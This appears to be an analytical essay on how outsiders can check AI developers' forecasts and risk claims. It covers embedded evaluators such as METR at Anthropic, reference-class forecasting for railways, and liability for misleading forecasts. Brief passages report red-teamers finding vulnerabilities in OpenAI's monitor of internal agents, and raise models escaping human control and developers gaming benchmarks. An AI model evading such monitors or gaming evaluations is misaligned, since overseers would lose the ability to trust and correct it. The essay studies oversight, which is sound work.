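In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". This is a serious objection because an assessor has to know that a document exists before requesting it. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen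 the arrangements over time.

Narrow access can still produce useful results. Before the November agreements, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reported that the pair found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny published *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

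### Government testers

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos and publishes results that developers may not like. Its weakness is that it has relied on developers' cooperation to see models before release.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the developer. A developer can't end such a review by withdrawing its permission. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market, so the Commission's powers are less certain over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

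### How fast is Anthropic accelerating?

From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They conducted about 15 staff interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

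Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

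METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. An engineer who finishes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run.

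Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI, compared with a time before AI helped at all. METR's figures compare progress with a later period. If progress is now twice as fast as in that period and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in that period, its total contribution would be a factor of about 2.2, which is above the threshold. This is one reason METR could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

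METR also saw a developer's private estimate alongside its published one, which outsiders almost never do. Anthropic's public August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

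In the earlier notation, P and B were close, since the published claim agreed with Anthropic's best private estimate. Anthropic distorted its confidence more than its estimate. Readers of "not yet" would reasonably conclude that the company was fairly sure it was below the threshold, but it was not that sure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distortion is small, but it tends to reassure readers about a threshold that was meant to provide an early warning.

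### The missing evidence

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing what it had to leave out, which included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is plausible, since a detailed explanation of why research has sped up could help them speed up their own. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and a company that wanted to hide how close it was to automating its research would benefit from the same redactions.

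Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full version. That would be closer to the Norwegian arrangement, because people with the power to act would see evidence that the public might not.

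Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the review midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an unwelcome answer. But Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and a bank can't cancel part of a government inspection halfway through.

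The review also came late. METR published its view of the threshold on November 5, 113 days after the July 15 cut-off for the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had issued system cards for at least two newer models. A Norwegian minister would have the same problem if the consultants' report arrived after construction had started.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answered no. The essay appeared four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, so it could not address those terms, but most of its objections still apply.

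Gyges first discussed personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR handles conflicts mainly by disclosing them and adding another reviewer. During the acceleration study, for example, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. This does more to keep bias out of individual findings than out of METR's general attitude towards a company where its staff have friends and might one day work.

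Gyges also questioned METR's finances. METR takes no payment for its assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges estimated that these were worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND that got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the donors had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof. METR has other support, though, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The tokens are probably the bigger concern, because METR needs them for its research and only the developers can supply them.

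The complaint that reviewers have too few staff is weaker, because a small team can test whether a survey supports a conclusion. METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, but Norway's consultants are also far outnumbered by the people who build a railway. A small team still can't watch everything a company does, even with six people at Anthropic.

METR's lack of legal authority may be the most important objection, though Gyges considered it the least important. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. One reader of METR's pilot report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR acknowledged in its November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and in May that its pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

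METR stood by its conclusions in May despite these limits, and it has been willing to criticize Anthropic publicly. METR (2026) stated that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and in November METR disputed how Anthropic viewed its own threshold. Mowshowitz noted that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. Its independence would be tested most if it concluded that the risk was high while Anthropic was preparing a major release.

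Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outside experts to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Its criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company, but do not address Anthropic's control over access. Gyges is right that such review is not regulation, but the comparison of the private and public August reports shows that it is a better check than the company's word alone.

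A fully independent reviewer would also have trouble checking developers' risk forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. CAPE's analysts have an easier task in this respect, because they and the contractors both measure costs in dollars.

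The same vagueness makes it hard to check later whether METR was right to agree that a risk was "low". Its estimates of acceleration are easier to test, but much of the reasoning behind them is secret. METR could publish a cryptographic hash of each unredacted report, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos found, and release the full text once it is no longer sensitive. Outsiders could then see how well METR judged the evidence.

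## Forecasts built on outside records

Even independent reviewers can be far too optimistic, as they were about the Sentinel missile. Another way to check a forecast is to ignore the project's plans and look at how similar projects turned out. Britain has required this for large transport projects since 2004. The method needs many similar projects with known results, and AI has very few.

### The outside view

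The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells what happened when the members estimated how long the job would take. Their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

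The expert had forecast the same project twice, first from the team's own plans, which psychologists call the inside view, and then from the record of other teams, which they call the outside view. Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended the outside view in 1979, and Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied it to business decisions in 2003. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. Nobody on the team could have listed the delays of the sixth year, but other teams' completion times already included similar delays.

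Knowing about the problem does not remove it. Kahneman and Tversky found that mistaken impressions remain convincing even to people who understand why those impressions are wrong.

### From records to a budget

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. It must be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
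2. Calculate the percentage by which each project exceeded its estimate, and put the results in order.
3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, find the percentage that matches it, and add that percentage to the new estimate. This addition is the uplift.

Flyvbjerg and COWI built forecasts this way for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. Their reference class for rail contained 46 projects, only three of them British. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), they looked for railways built under similar regulations and contracts, and used statistical tests to check that the projects were comparable. Half of the railways had overrun their budgets by no more than 40%, and four-fifths by no more than 57%.

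| Chance of staying within budget | Road uplift | Rail uplift | Budget for a railway estimated at £300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | £420 million |
| 80% | 32% | 57% | £471 million |
| 90% | 45% | 68% | £504 million |

Flyvbjerg's own version of this example gives £504 million as the budget for 80% certainty, but that figure is for 90%. A ministry that pays for dozens of railways can accept a 50% chance of overrunning each budget, because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but a city building its only tram line needs more certainty. Planners may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the people who planned the projects in the class.

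### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a tram in Edinburgh. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), the council-owned company promoting the tram, expected Line 2 to cost about £320 million, which was a base estimate of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base estimate and found a 50% chance that the line would cost no more than £357 million and an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. It thought even these figures were probably low because the plans were at an early stage.

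*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how TIE gradually abandoned the method. In 2005 TIE classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from three road projects. That gave a starting uplift of 44%, which TIE cut to 24% because it was making progress on managing the 237 risks it had identified. By 2006 TIE had dropped the uplift entirely. For the final business case in 2007, it relied on its own list of risks and set aside 15%, which was supposedly enough for a 90% chance of staying within budget. The 2004 rail data implied that the same chance required an allowance of 68%.

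Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reported that the council had planned a line from the airport to Newhaven with a budget of £545 million. The line that opened in 2014 ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. According to The Independent, the accepted cost was £776 million until a public inquiry included borrowing, compensation and unsettled claims, which raised it to £835.7 million. Neither figure is directly comparable with Arup's £400 million, which covered only Line 2. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation. A 57% uplift on the approved estimate would therefore have roughly covered the cost, though for a shorter line than the city had approved.

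The Herald reported that the inquiry criticised TIE for not following the official guidance on optimism bias. The inquiry's chairman, Lord Hardie, recommended that the business case for any future light railway should allow for this bias (*Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations*, The Edinburgh Reporter, 2023). Several outside bodies had reviewed the tram before construction, mostly by checking TIE's judgement against other judgements. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought these reviewers might have overlooked risks because they were given poor evidence.

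### Results in Britain and elsewhere

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after the government adopted the method. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 British public projects. The government had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. Planners of 68 American projects, who used computer simulations instead, aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of those projects stayed within budget.

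Chance could explain Britain's better-than-promised result. If each project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of 39 would do so about 10% of the time. The American shortfall is much too large to be explained by chance. The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the improvement because the earlier study covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads.

The 167 roads in Flyvbjerg's original study, which overran by an average of 20.4%, are a closer match. If British planners had continued to underestimate roads by that much and simply added the 15% uplift, their average overrun would have been:

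1.204 / 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4.7%

Park's British roads also overran by an average of 4.7%. The match is partly luck, because individual results ranged from 31% under budget to 176% over. Still, it suggests that planners may have been no better at estimating than before, and that the uplift accounted for most of the improvement. The method isn't designed to do more than this. If so, part of the success, as in Norway, comes from having a bigger budget to stay within.

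Researchers have reported good results with the method in other industries. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which a consultancy wrote for the British government in 2020, cites a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, two small studies of British offshore wind farms and one of the Bujagali hydropower dam. The consultancy uses Flyvbjerg's database, so it has a stake in the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count a dozen independent evaluations in the method's favour. Flyvbjerg and others also used it midway through construction of a high-speed railway in Hong Kong to assess whether the remaining money would last, but that work did not test the method.

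Park points out that in the earlier evaluations, researchers worked out what the method would have predicted for projects already finished. Such a study can show that the statistics work, but not how promoters would have reacted to corrections, because they wrote their estimates without expecting any.

### Disputed classes and determined promoters

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called a lump-sum uplift "a gross oversimplification of reality" and cited the Edinburgh tram as a case where it failed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the simplification is more accurate on average than more detailed estimates, and that one project in five should exceed a budget set at 80% certainty. That is correct, but it also means that refuting the method would take a long series of forecasts rather than a single project.

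The uplift also depends heavily on the class. The table adds a forecast that Flyvbjerg made for a proposed Dutch line.

| Class of rail projects | Projects | Uplift for even odds | Uplift for 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| British guidance, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Dutch line, 2006 | 68 | 39% | 64% |
| British update, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| British projects in that update | 18 | 12% | 68% |

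Under the 2020 figures, the £300 million railway needs a budget of £357 million, instead of £420 million, for an even chance of staying within it. The 18 British projects seem the best match for a new British railway, but the 2020 update sets a minimum of 20 projects per class. A forecaster has to balance how similar the past projects are against how many there are, and a promoter can argue for whichever class gives the lowest figure, as TIE did when it compared a tram with three roads.

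A generous budget can also encourage waste. Flyvbjerg quotes a saying from the construction business that reserves "will be spent simply because they are there". If managers feel free to spend a whole £471 million budget, the railway may cost £471 million even if it could have cost £420 million, and the records will then make the forecast look sound. Setting lower targets for agencies, as Norway does, is one way to address this.

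Promoters can also cancel out the uplift in advance by lowering their estimates. Park mentions the worry that planners will become more optimistic once they know that someone will adjust their figures. A promoter who wants a railway's estimate to come to £300 million after a 40% uplift can submit a figure of £214 million. If many promoters did this, later projects would show larger overruns, officials would raise the uplift, and promoters would cut their estimates further. The British road results show no sign of this, but road planners may have had little reason to lower their estimates.

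Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree about how well the method works against deliberate misrepresentation. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce every kind of bias if independent agencies do the check. Flyvbjerg thought it would help little where promoters profit from inaccuracy, unless someone also rewards accurate forecasts and punishes misleading ones. The Edinburgh case supports Flyvbjerg's view, because TIE had the right uplift in 2004 and was free to drop it.

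### Trend lines for AI

Forecasters have no set of completed AGI projects whose delays they could average, so they use the measured abilities of past models and assume that progress will continue at a similar rate. Two series of measurements suit this purpose best because organisations that don't sell AI models compile them.

To calculate a time horizon, METR has a model attempt each task several times, then fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The best results, ordered by model release date, have doubled at a fairly steady rate. The Mythos preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes, at 80% success, predates the longer tasks METR added in November, so anyone combining old and new results needs to check that they use the same scale.

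The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the published results. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and said that this beat the trend. Astra had come out about two months earlier, and at 14 points a year the record would have risen by only 2.6 points in that time.

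### Checking OpenAI's date against the trend

When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, an outsider could have checked the date against METR's trend. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of about 2.28 hours at 50% success, and the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days. OpenAI declared success on September 6, 2026, 395 days after GPT-5's release. The trend implied a horizon by then of:

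2.28 × 2^(395/135) ≈ 17 hours

That is about two working days. OpenAI's eventual definition included some tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the trend would have reached that length in early November 2026, two months after OpenAI's date. The goal was slightly ambitious, but someone with no stake in OpenAI could have chosen a similar date.

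The answer depends heavily on how reliable the intern has to be. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, and at the same rate of doubling it would reach three working days in October 2027. OpenAI never said what success rate it had in mind, and that omission matters far more here than any slanting of the date. METR's tasks are also easier to score than most research, so even if the extrapolation is correct, the system might not be able to do an intern's job.

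The trend turned out to be too slow. It implied a horizon of 1.7 hours at 80% success by May 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview that month. Someone who had used the trend to correct OpenAI's supposed optimism would have moved the date in the wrong direction. Like a cost estimate, an extrapolation needs a range based on how far earlier extrapolations missed. The record of those errors is still short, and the recent ones have mostly been underestimates.

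The Epoch index is harder to compare with a developer's promise. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the best score rises 14 points a year, it will be about 193 by then. But nobody knows whether a model that scores 193 could run a research project, because the scale only ranks models and benchmarks against one another. The index is better for checking a claim that progress has sped up or stalled than for predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

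Developers could learn to influence both measures. A company that knows investors are watching an index has a reason to train its models on tests like those in the index, much as a railway promoter has a reason to cut the base estimate. The index would then stay on trend while the abilities people care about improved more slowly.

### The developers' own errors as a class

The closest equivalent to the railway projects Flyvbjerg studied would be the developers' own past announcements. A forecaster would divide the actual wait by the promised wait for each announcement, then multiply the next promised wait by the typical ratio.

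Three of the widely quoted claims from 2024 and 2025 that had come due by December 2026 allow a rough ratio of actual to predicted time. Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human within a year, then added at least another year, so his ratio is two or more. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. After 14 months Anthropic had not clearly reached that share, so his ratio may also exceed two. OpenAI says its AI research intern arrived on time, which gives a ratio of one.

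OpenAI announced its March 2028 target for an AI researcher 29 months in advance. Doubling that wait, based on three developers' past errors, gives a forecast of August 2030. Relying instead on OpenAI's single success, with its AI intern, leaves the forecast at March 2028, more than two years earlier.

Three cases are also too few to set the kind of margin used in budgets. If the next announcement is drawn from the same class as the last three, it has a one in four chance of turning out worse than all of them. Even a margin based on the worst ratio on record would therefore have only a 75% chance of being large enough, less than the 80% certainty that British officials ask for in the budget of a local tram.

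The reference class is small because few companies make such forecasts, and executives often don't give a date or define what they are predicting. Many forecasts are also not yet due, and excluding them biases the class toward short-term forecasts.

The shortage of checkable forecasts is partly the developers' choice. If five companies each published four forecasts a year, each with a date, a definition and an outside judge, there would be 20 within a year. The forecasts could be modest, such as a score on a named test or the share of support requests that AI resolves without help. They would provide little direct evidence about AGI, but they would show which companies habitually promise too much.

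### Catastrophes with no past frequency

The method doesn't work for risk ratings, because the catastrophes they cover have never happened. A few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low, especially since the models of those years were less capable than the ones now being rated. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Even skilled forecasters disagree widely when they have no frequency to start from. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use halving in a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Asking both groups to suppose that AI progress had tripled in speed did not close the gap. The survey was a small pilot, but a few unusual answers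 can't explain a difference of at least 36 times. A developer could cite this survey as a respectable source for whichever rating it wanted, low or high.

Incidents and near misses are the best available substitute. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is roughly the number of serious incidents a year multiplied by the share that would become catastrophes. With five serious incidents a year, the risk is about 5% a year if that share is one in 100, and 0.05% if it is one in 10,000. Forecasters can count the incidents, but they have to guess the share, which probably rises as models become more capable.

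The count depends on how hard a company looks, as Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth break-in showed. A company that searches carefully may report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models are safer. The comparison would be fairer if companies also reported how many transcripts they searched. A developer could also publish how many such incidents it expects over the next six months. Outsiders could check that forecast, though it would cover only part of what a "low" rating means.

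## Liability for misleading forecasts

Courts and regulators can penalize a forecaster for a misleading forecast, while independent reviewers can only expose it. In the shading formula, liability raises c, the developer's loss if someone catches the distortion. Investors have sued over traffic and earnings forecasts for decades, but laws against misleading statements about AI risk are new and almost untested.

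### Three Australian tunnels

In the 2000s, private investors paid for several Australian toll tunnels because of traffic forecasts that proved far too high. An offer document for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel cited a forecast by the engineering firm AECOM of about 100,000 vehicles a day within 18 months of opening. Traffic averaged 24,000 vehicles a day in the first six months of tolls, according to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012). The operator went bankrupt in February 2011. InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that the tunnel cost A$3 billion to build and that a new owner bought it for A$618 million.

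AECOM paid A$280 million to the operator's creditors in 2015. About 700 investors brought a separate class action, and their law firm, Maurice Blackburn, obtained a settlement of A$121 million from AECOM and two other companies. The settlement involved no admission of liability, according to *River City Motorway*, a summary by Omni Bridgeway, which financed the claim. The investors received their last payments in November 2016, more than six years after the tolls began.

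The investors accused AECOM of misleading and deceptive conduct. Under Australian law, a statement about the future is misleading if the person making it had no reasonable grounds for it. A forecaster can therefore be liable even if it published exactly what it believed (B in the earlier notation).

Airport Link, another Brisbane tunnel, opened in July 2012, and its operator went into receivership seven months later. Global Construction Review's *Arup in $1.6bn lawsuit over traffic forecasts for Brisbane toll PPP* describes the claim against Arup, which had forecast the traffic. In court, Arup's former lead forecaster, Gerard Cavanagh, agreed with the opposing lawyer that the model had treated the toll road as cheaper for drivers because tolls were collected electronically, and that this was "totally and utterly absurd". Arup then settled, reportedly for more than $100 million (Global Construction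 Review, *Arup settles Australian lawsuit*). Cavanagh's answers show that the forecast was bad, but not that anyone at Arup knew this when investors relied on it. They also show that a lawsuit can raise p, the chance of detection, because lawyers can question forecasters under oath.

Arup had warned Edinburgh in 2004 that its tram would probably cost more than the promoter expected. It was reviewing someone else's plan there, whereas in Brisbane it was advising a consortium that wanted to build the road. The contrast fits the view that a forecaster's client matters as much as its skill, though different staff and a harder problem may explain part of it.

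An outside consultancy forecast Airport Link's traffic much more accurately. Veitch Lister Consulting says in *Incorrect Reporting by Australian Financial Review* that it forecast 54,000 vehicles on a weekday, while the operator's advisers forecast 195,000. Press reports put actual traffic at between a quarter and a third of Arup's forecast, which implies roughly 49,000 to 65,000 vehicles. But the consultancy published its figure four years after the offer document and a week before the tunnel opened, so the figure could not have helped the original investors, and the consultancy may have had better data.

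Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel opened in 2007 and went into receivership in 2010, which Saulwick (2012) blamed on "wildly optimistic traffic forecasts" and an inability to pay its debts. AMP Capital, which had invested A$80 million on behalf of two pension funds, sued the forecasters Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen Hamilton in 2009, according to BPC Law's *Compensation court fight shines a light on toll road pitfalls*. The case was still going in late 2012. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* later gave a settlement figure, but it is identical to the one for Clem7's investors, so ENR may have confused the two cases.

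Because the Clem7 and Airport Link cases settled, no court decided whether the forecasts were unreasonable or dishonest. Selection among bidders probably contributed to the errors, since a bidder that expects more traffic can offer the government better terms. But if three bidders make honest forecasts with a standard deviation of 30%, the highest will be only about 25% too high on average, whereas Arup's forecast was three to four times the actual traffic.

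AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads after its settlement, while ENR believed Arup still offered the service. Investors became less willing to invest in new roads. New South Wales paid for much of the early work on WestConnex, a later Sydney motorway, and sold a majority stake to private investors in 2018. The lawsuits therefore changed who made forecasts and who bore the risk, but there is little evidence on whether they made forecasts more accurate. If careful firms stop forecasting because they fear lawsuits, investors may have to rely on reckless ones.

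### Forecasts and the prospectus in American law

American companies that already trade on the stock market have more protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that shields certain forward-looking statements from investors' lawsuits. An investor loses if the company identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading.

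Several appeals courts have treated good enough warnings and a company's belief in its forecast as separate defences under the safe harbor. A company with good enough warnings may therefore escape a private lawsuit even if it did not believe its forecast. The safe harbor does not bind the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can still sue.

Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers in an IPO know little about the company and have no past forecasts to check. If the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

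Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50, and the price falls to $30 when investors discover a false statement in the prospectus. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $20 each, or $2 billion in total. The company could reduce this by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

*Omnicare* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion, unlike a statement of fact, is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if the statement is misleading because it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion. Suppose a developer wrote in its prospectus that it believed the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. The statement would be false if its managers privately thought the risk was high. It could be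 misleading if they sincerely thought the risk was low but didn't mention that their monitoring missed most harmful actions.

This is close to a legal test for P − B, but companies can avoid it by saying less. Most American companies leave revenue forecasts out of an IPO prospectus. A developer can therefore satisfy the strictest rules with a document that contains no timeline, while investors get timelines from old interviews with its chief executive.

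### What companies forecast when they felt protected

Private companies that joined the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) often forecast their revenue several years ahead, including some that had hardly sold anything yet. A SPAC, also called a blank-check company, raises money from the public before it has any business, and the private company it merges with doesn't need an IPO of its own. Before 2024, many lawyers believed that the safe harbor covered forecasts made for these mergers.

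*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Elizabeth Blankespoor and colleagues) found that only about 35% of companies that went public through SPACs met or exceeded their revenue forecasts. Honest forecasts aimed at the middle of the likely range would have been met or exceeded about half the time. Michael Dambra, Omri Even-Tov and Kimberlyn George found that the companies with the most ambitious growth forecasts attracted small investors, and that their stocks later tended to perform poorly.

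Legal protection may not be the main reason for these errors. SPACs attracted young companies with uncertain prospects, SPAC organisers usually lost money if they failed to complete a merger, and the pandemic disrupted many businesses. Companies that chose an ordinary IPO published too few forecasts for a good comparison.

Established companies seem to have reacted differently to the same protection. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and drug companies and found that they published more forecasts after Congress created the safe harbor in 1995, but did not find that the forecasts became less accurate. Like a railway's promoter, the owners of a private company need to persuade a SPAC's shareholders only once, whereas an established company has to face the same investors every quarter.

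In January 2024 the SEC removed the safe harbor for SPAC mergers, made the private company share legal responsibility for the registration statement, and required more explanation of the assumptions behind forecasts. The number of new SPACs had already fallen from 613 in 2021 to 31 in 2023, so any change in the quality of forecasts since then could reflect the kind of companies that still choose this route rather than the new rules.

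### False claims about AI products

American regulators have had more success with claims about what an AI product already does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general writing.

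Also in 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

An investigator can settle such cases by testing the product or counting the workers, but nobody can settle a dispute over a timeline that way before the date arrives. Frontier developers' most checkable claims, such as a benchmark score or the share of code that AI writes, are more like Workado's accuracy figure than a predicted date for AGI.

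### California's ban on misleading safety statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These bans aren't limited to official reports, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview. They could also apply to a company that exaggerates a danger.

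The ban covers a false date for AGI only if the date also misleads people about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Investors' losses on shares don't count as property damage.

A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The defence could fail if the developer sincerely believed a rating of "low" but had ignored contrary evidence, or if it published a defensible rating it didn't believe.

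Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for a violation, and only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation. The company in the earlier example gained $1 billion, 1,000 times the maximum fine, by keeping a model's rating just below a threshold. Even if detection were certain, a fine that small would hardly discourage a company that cared only about money, though damage to its reputation might matter more.

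The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters made to an earlier, stricter draft to answer its opponents. The supporters cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith defence and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also made the summaries that developers send the state about internally used models confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what the company tells the public.

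A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must keep the full version for five years. If the attorney general later suspects that the redactions hid something, the evidence should still exist.

### Employees who report

A false risk statement is hard to recognise from outside the company, so the attorney general may depend on employees to report it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or appropriate people inside the company about a violation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

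These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff at Anthropic, probably don't qualify because they work for another organisation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a legal violation.

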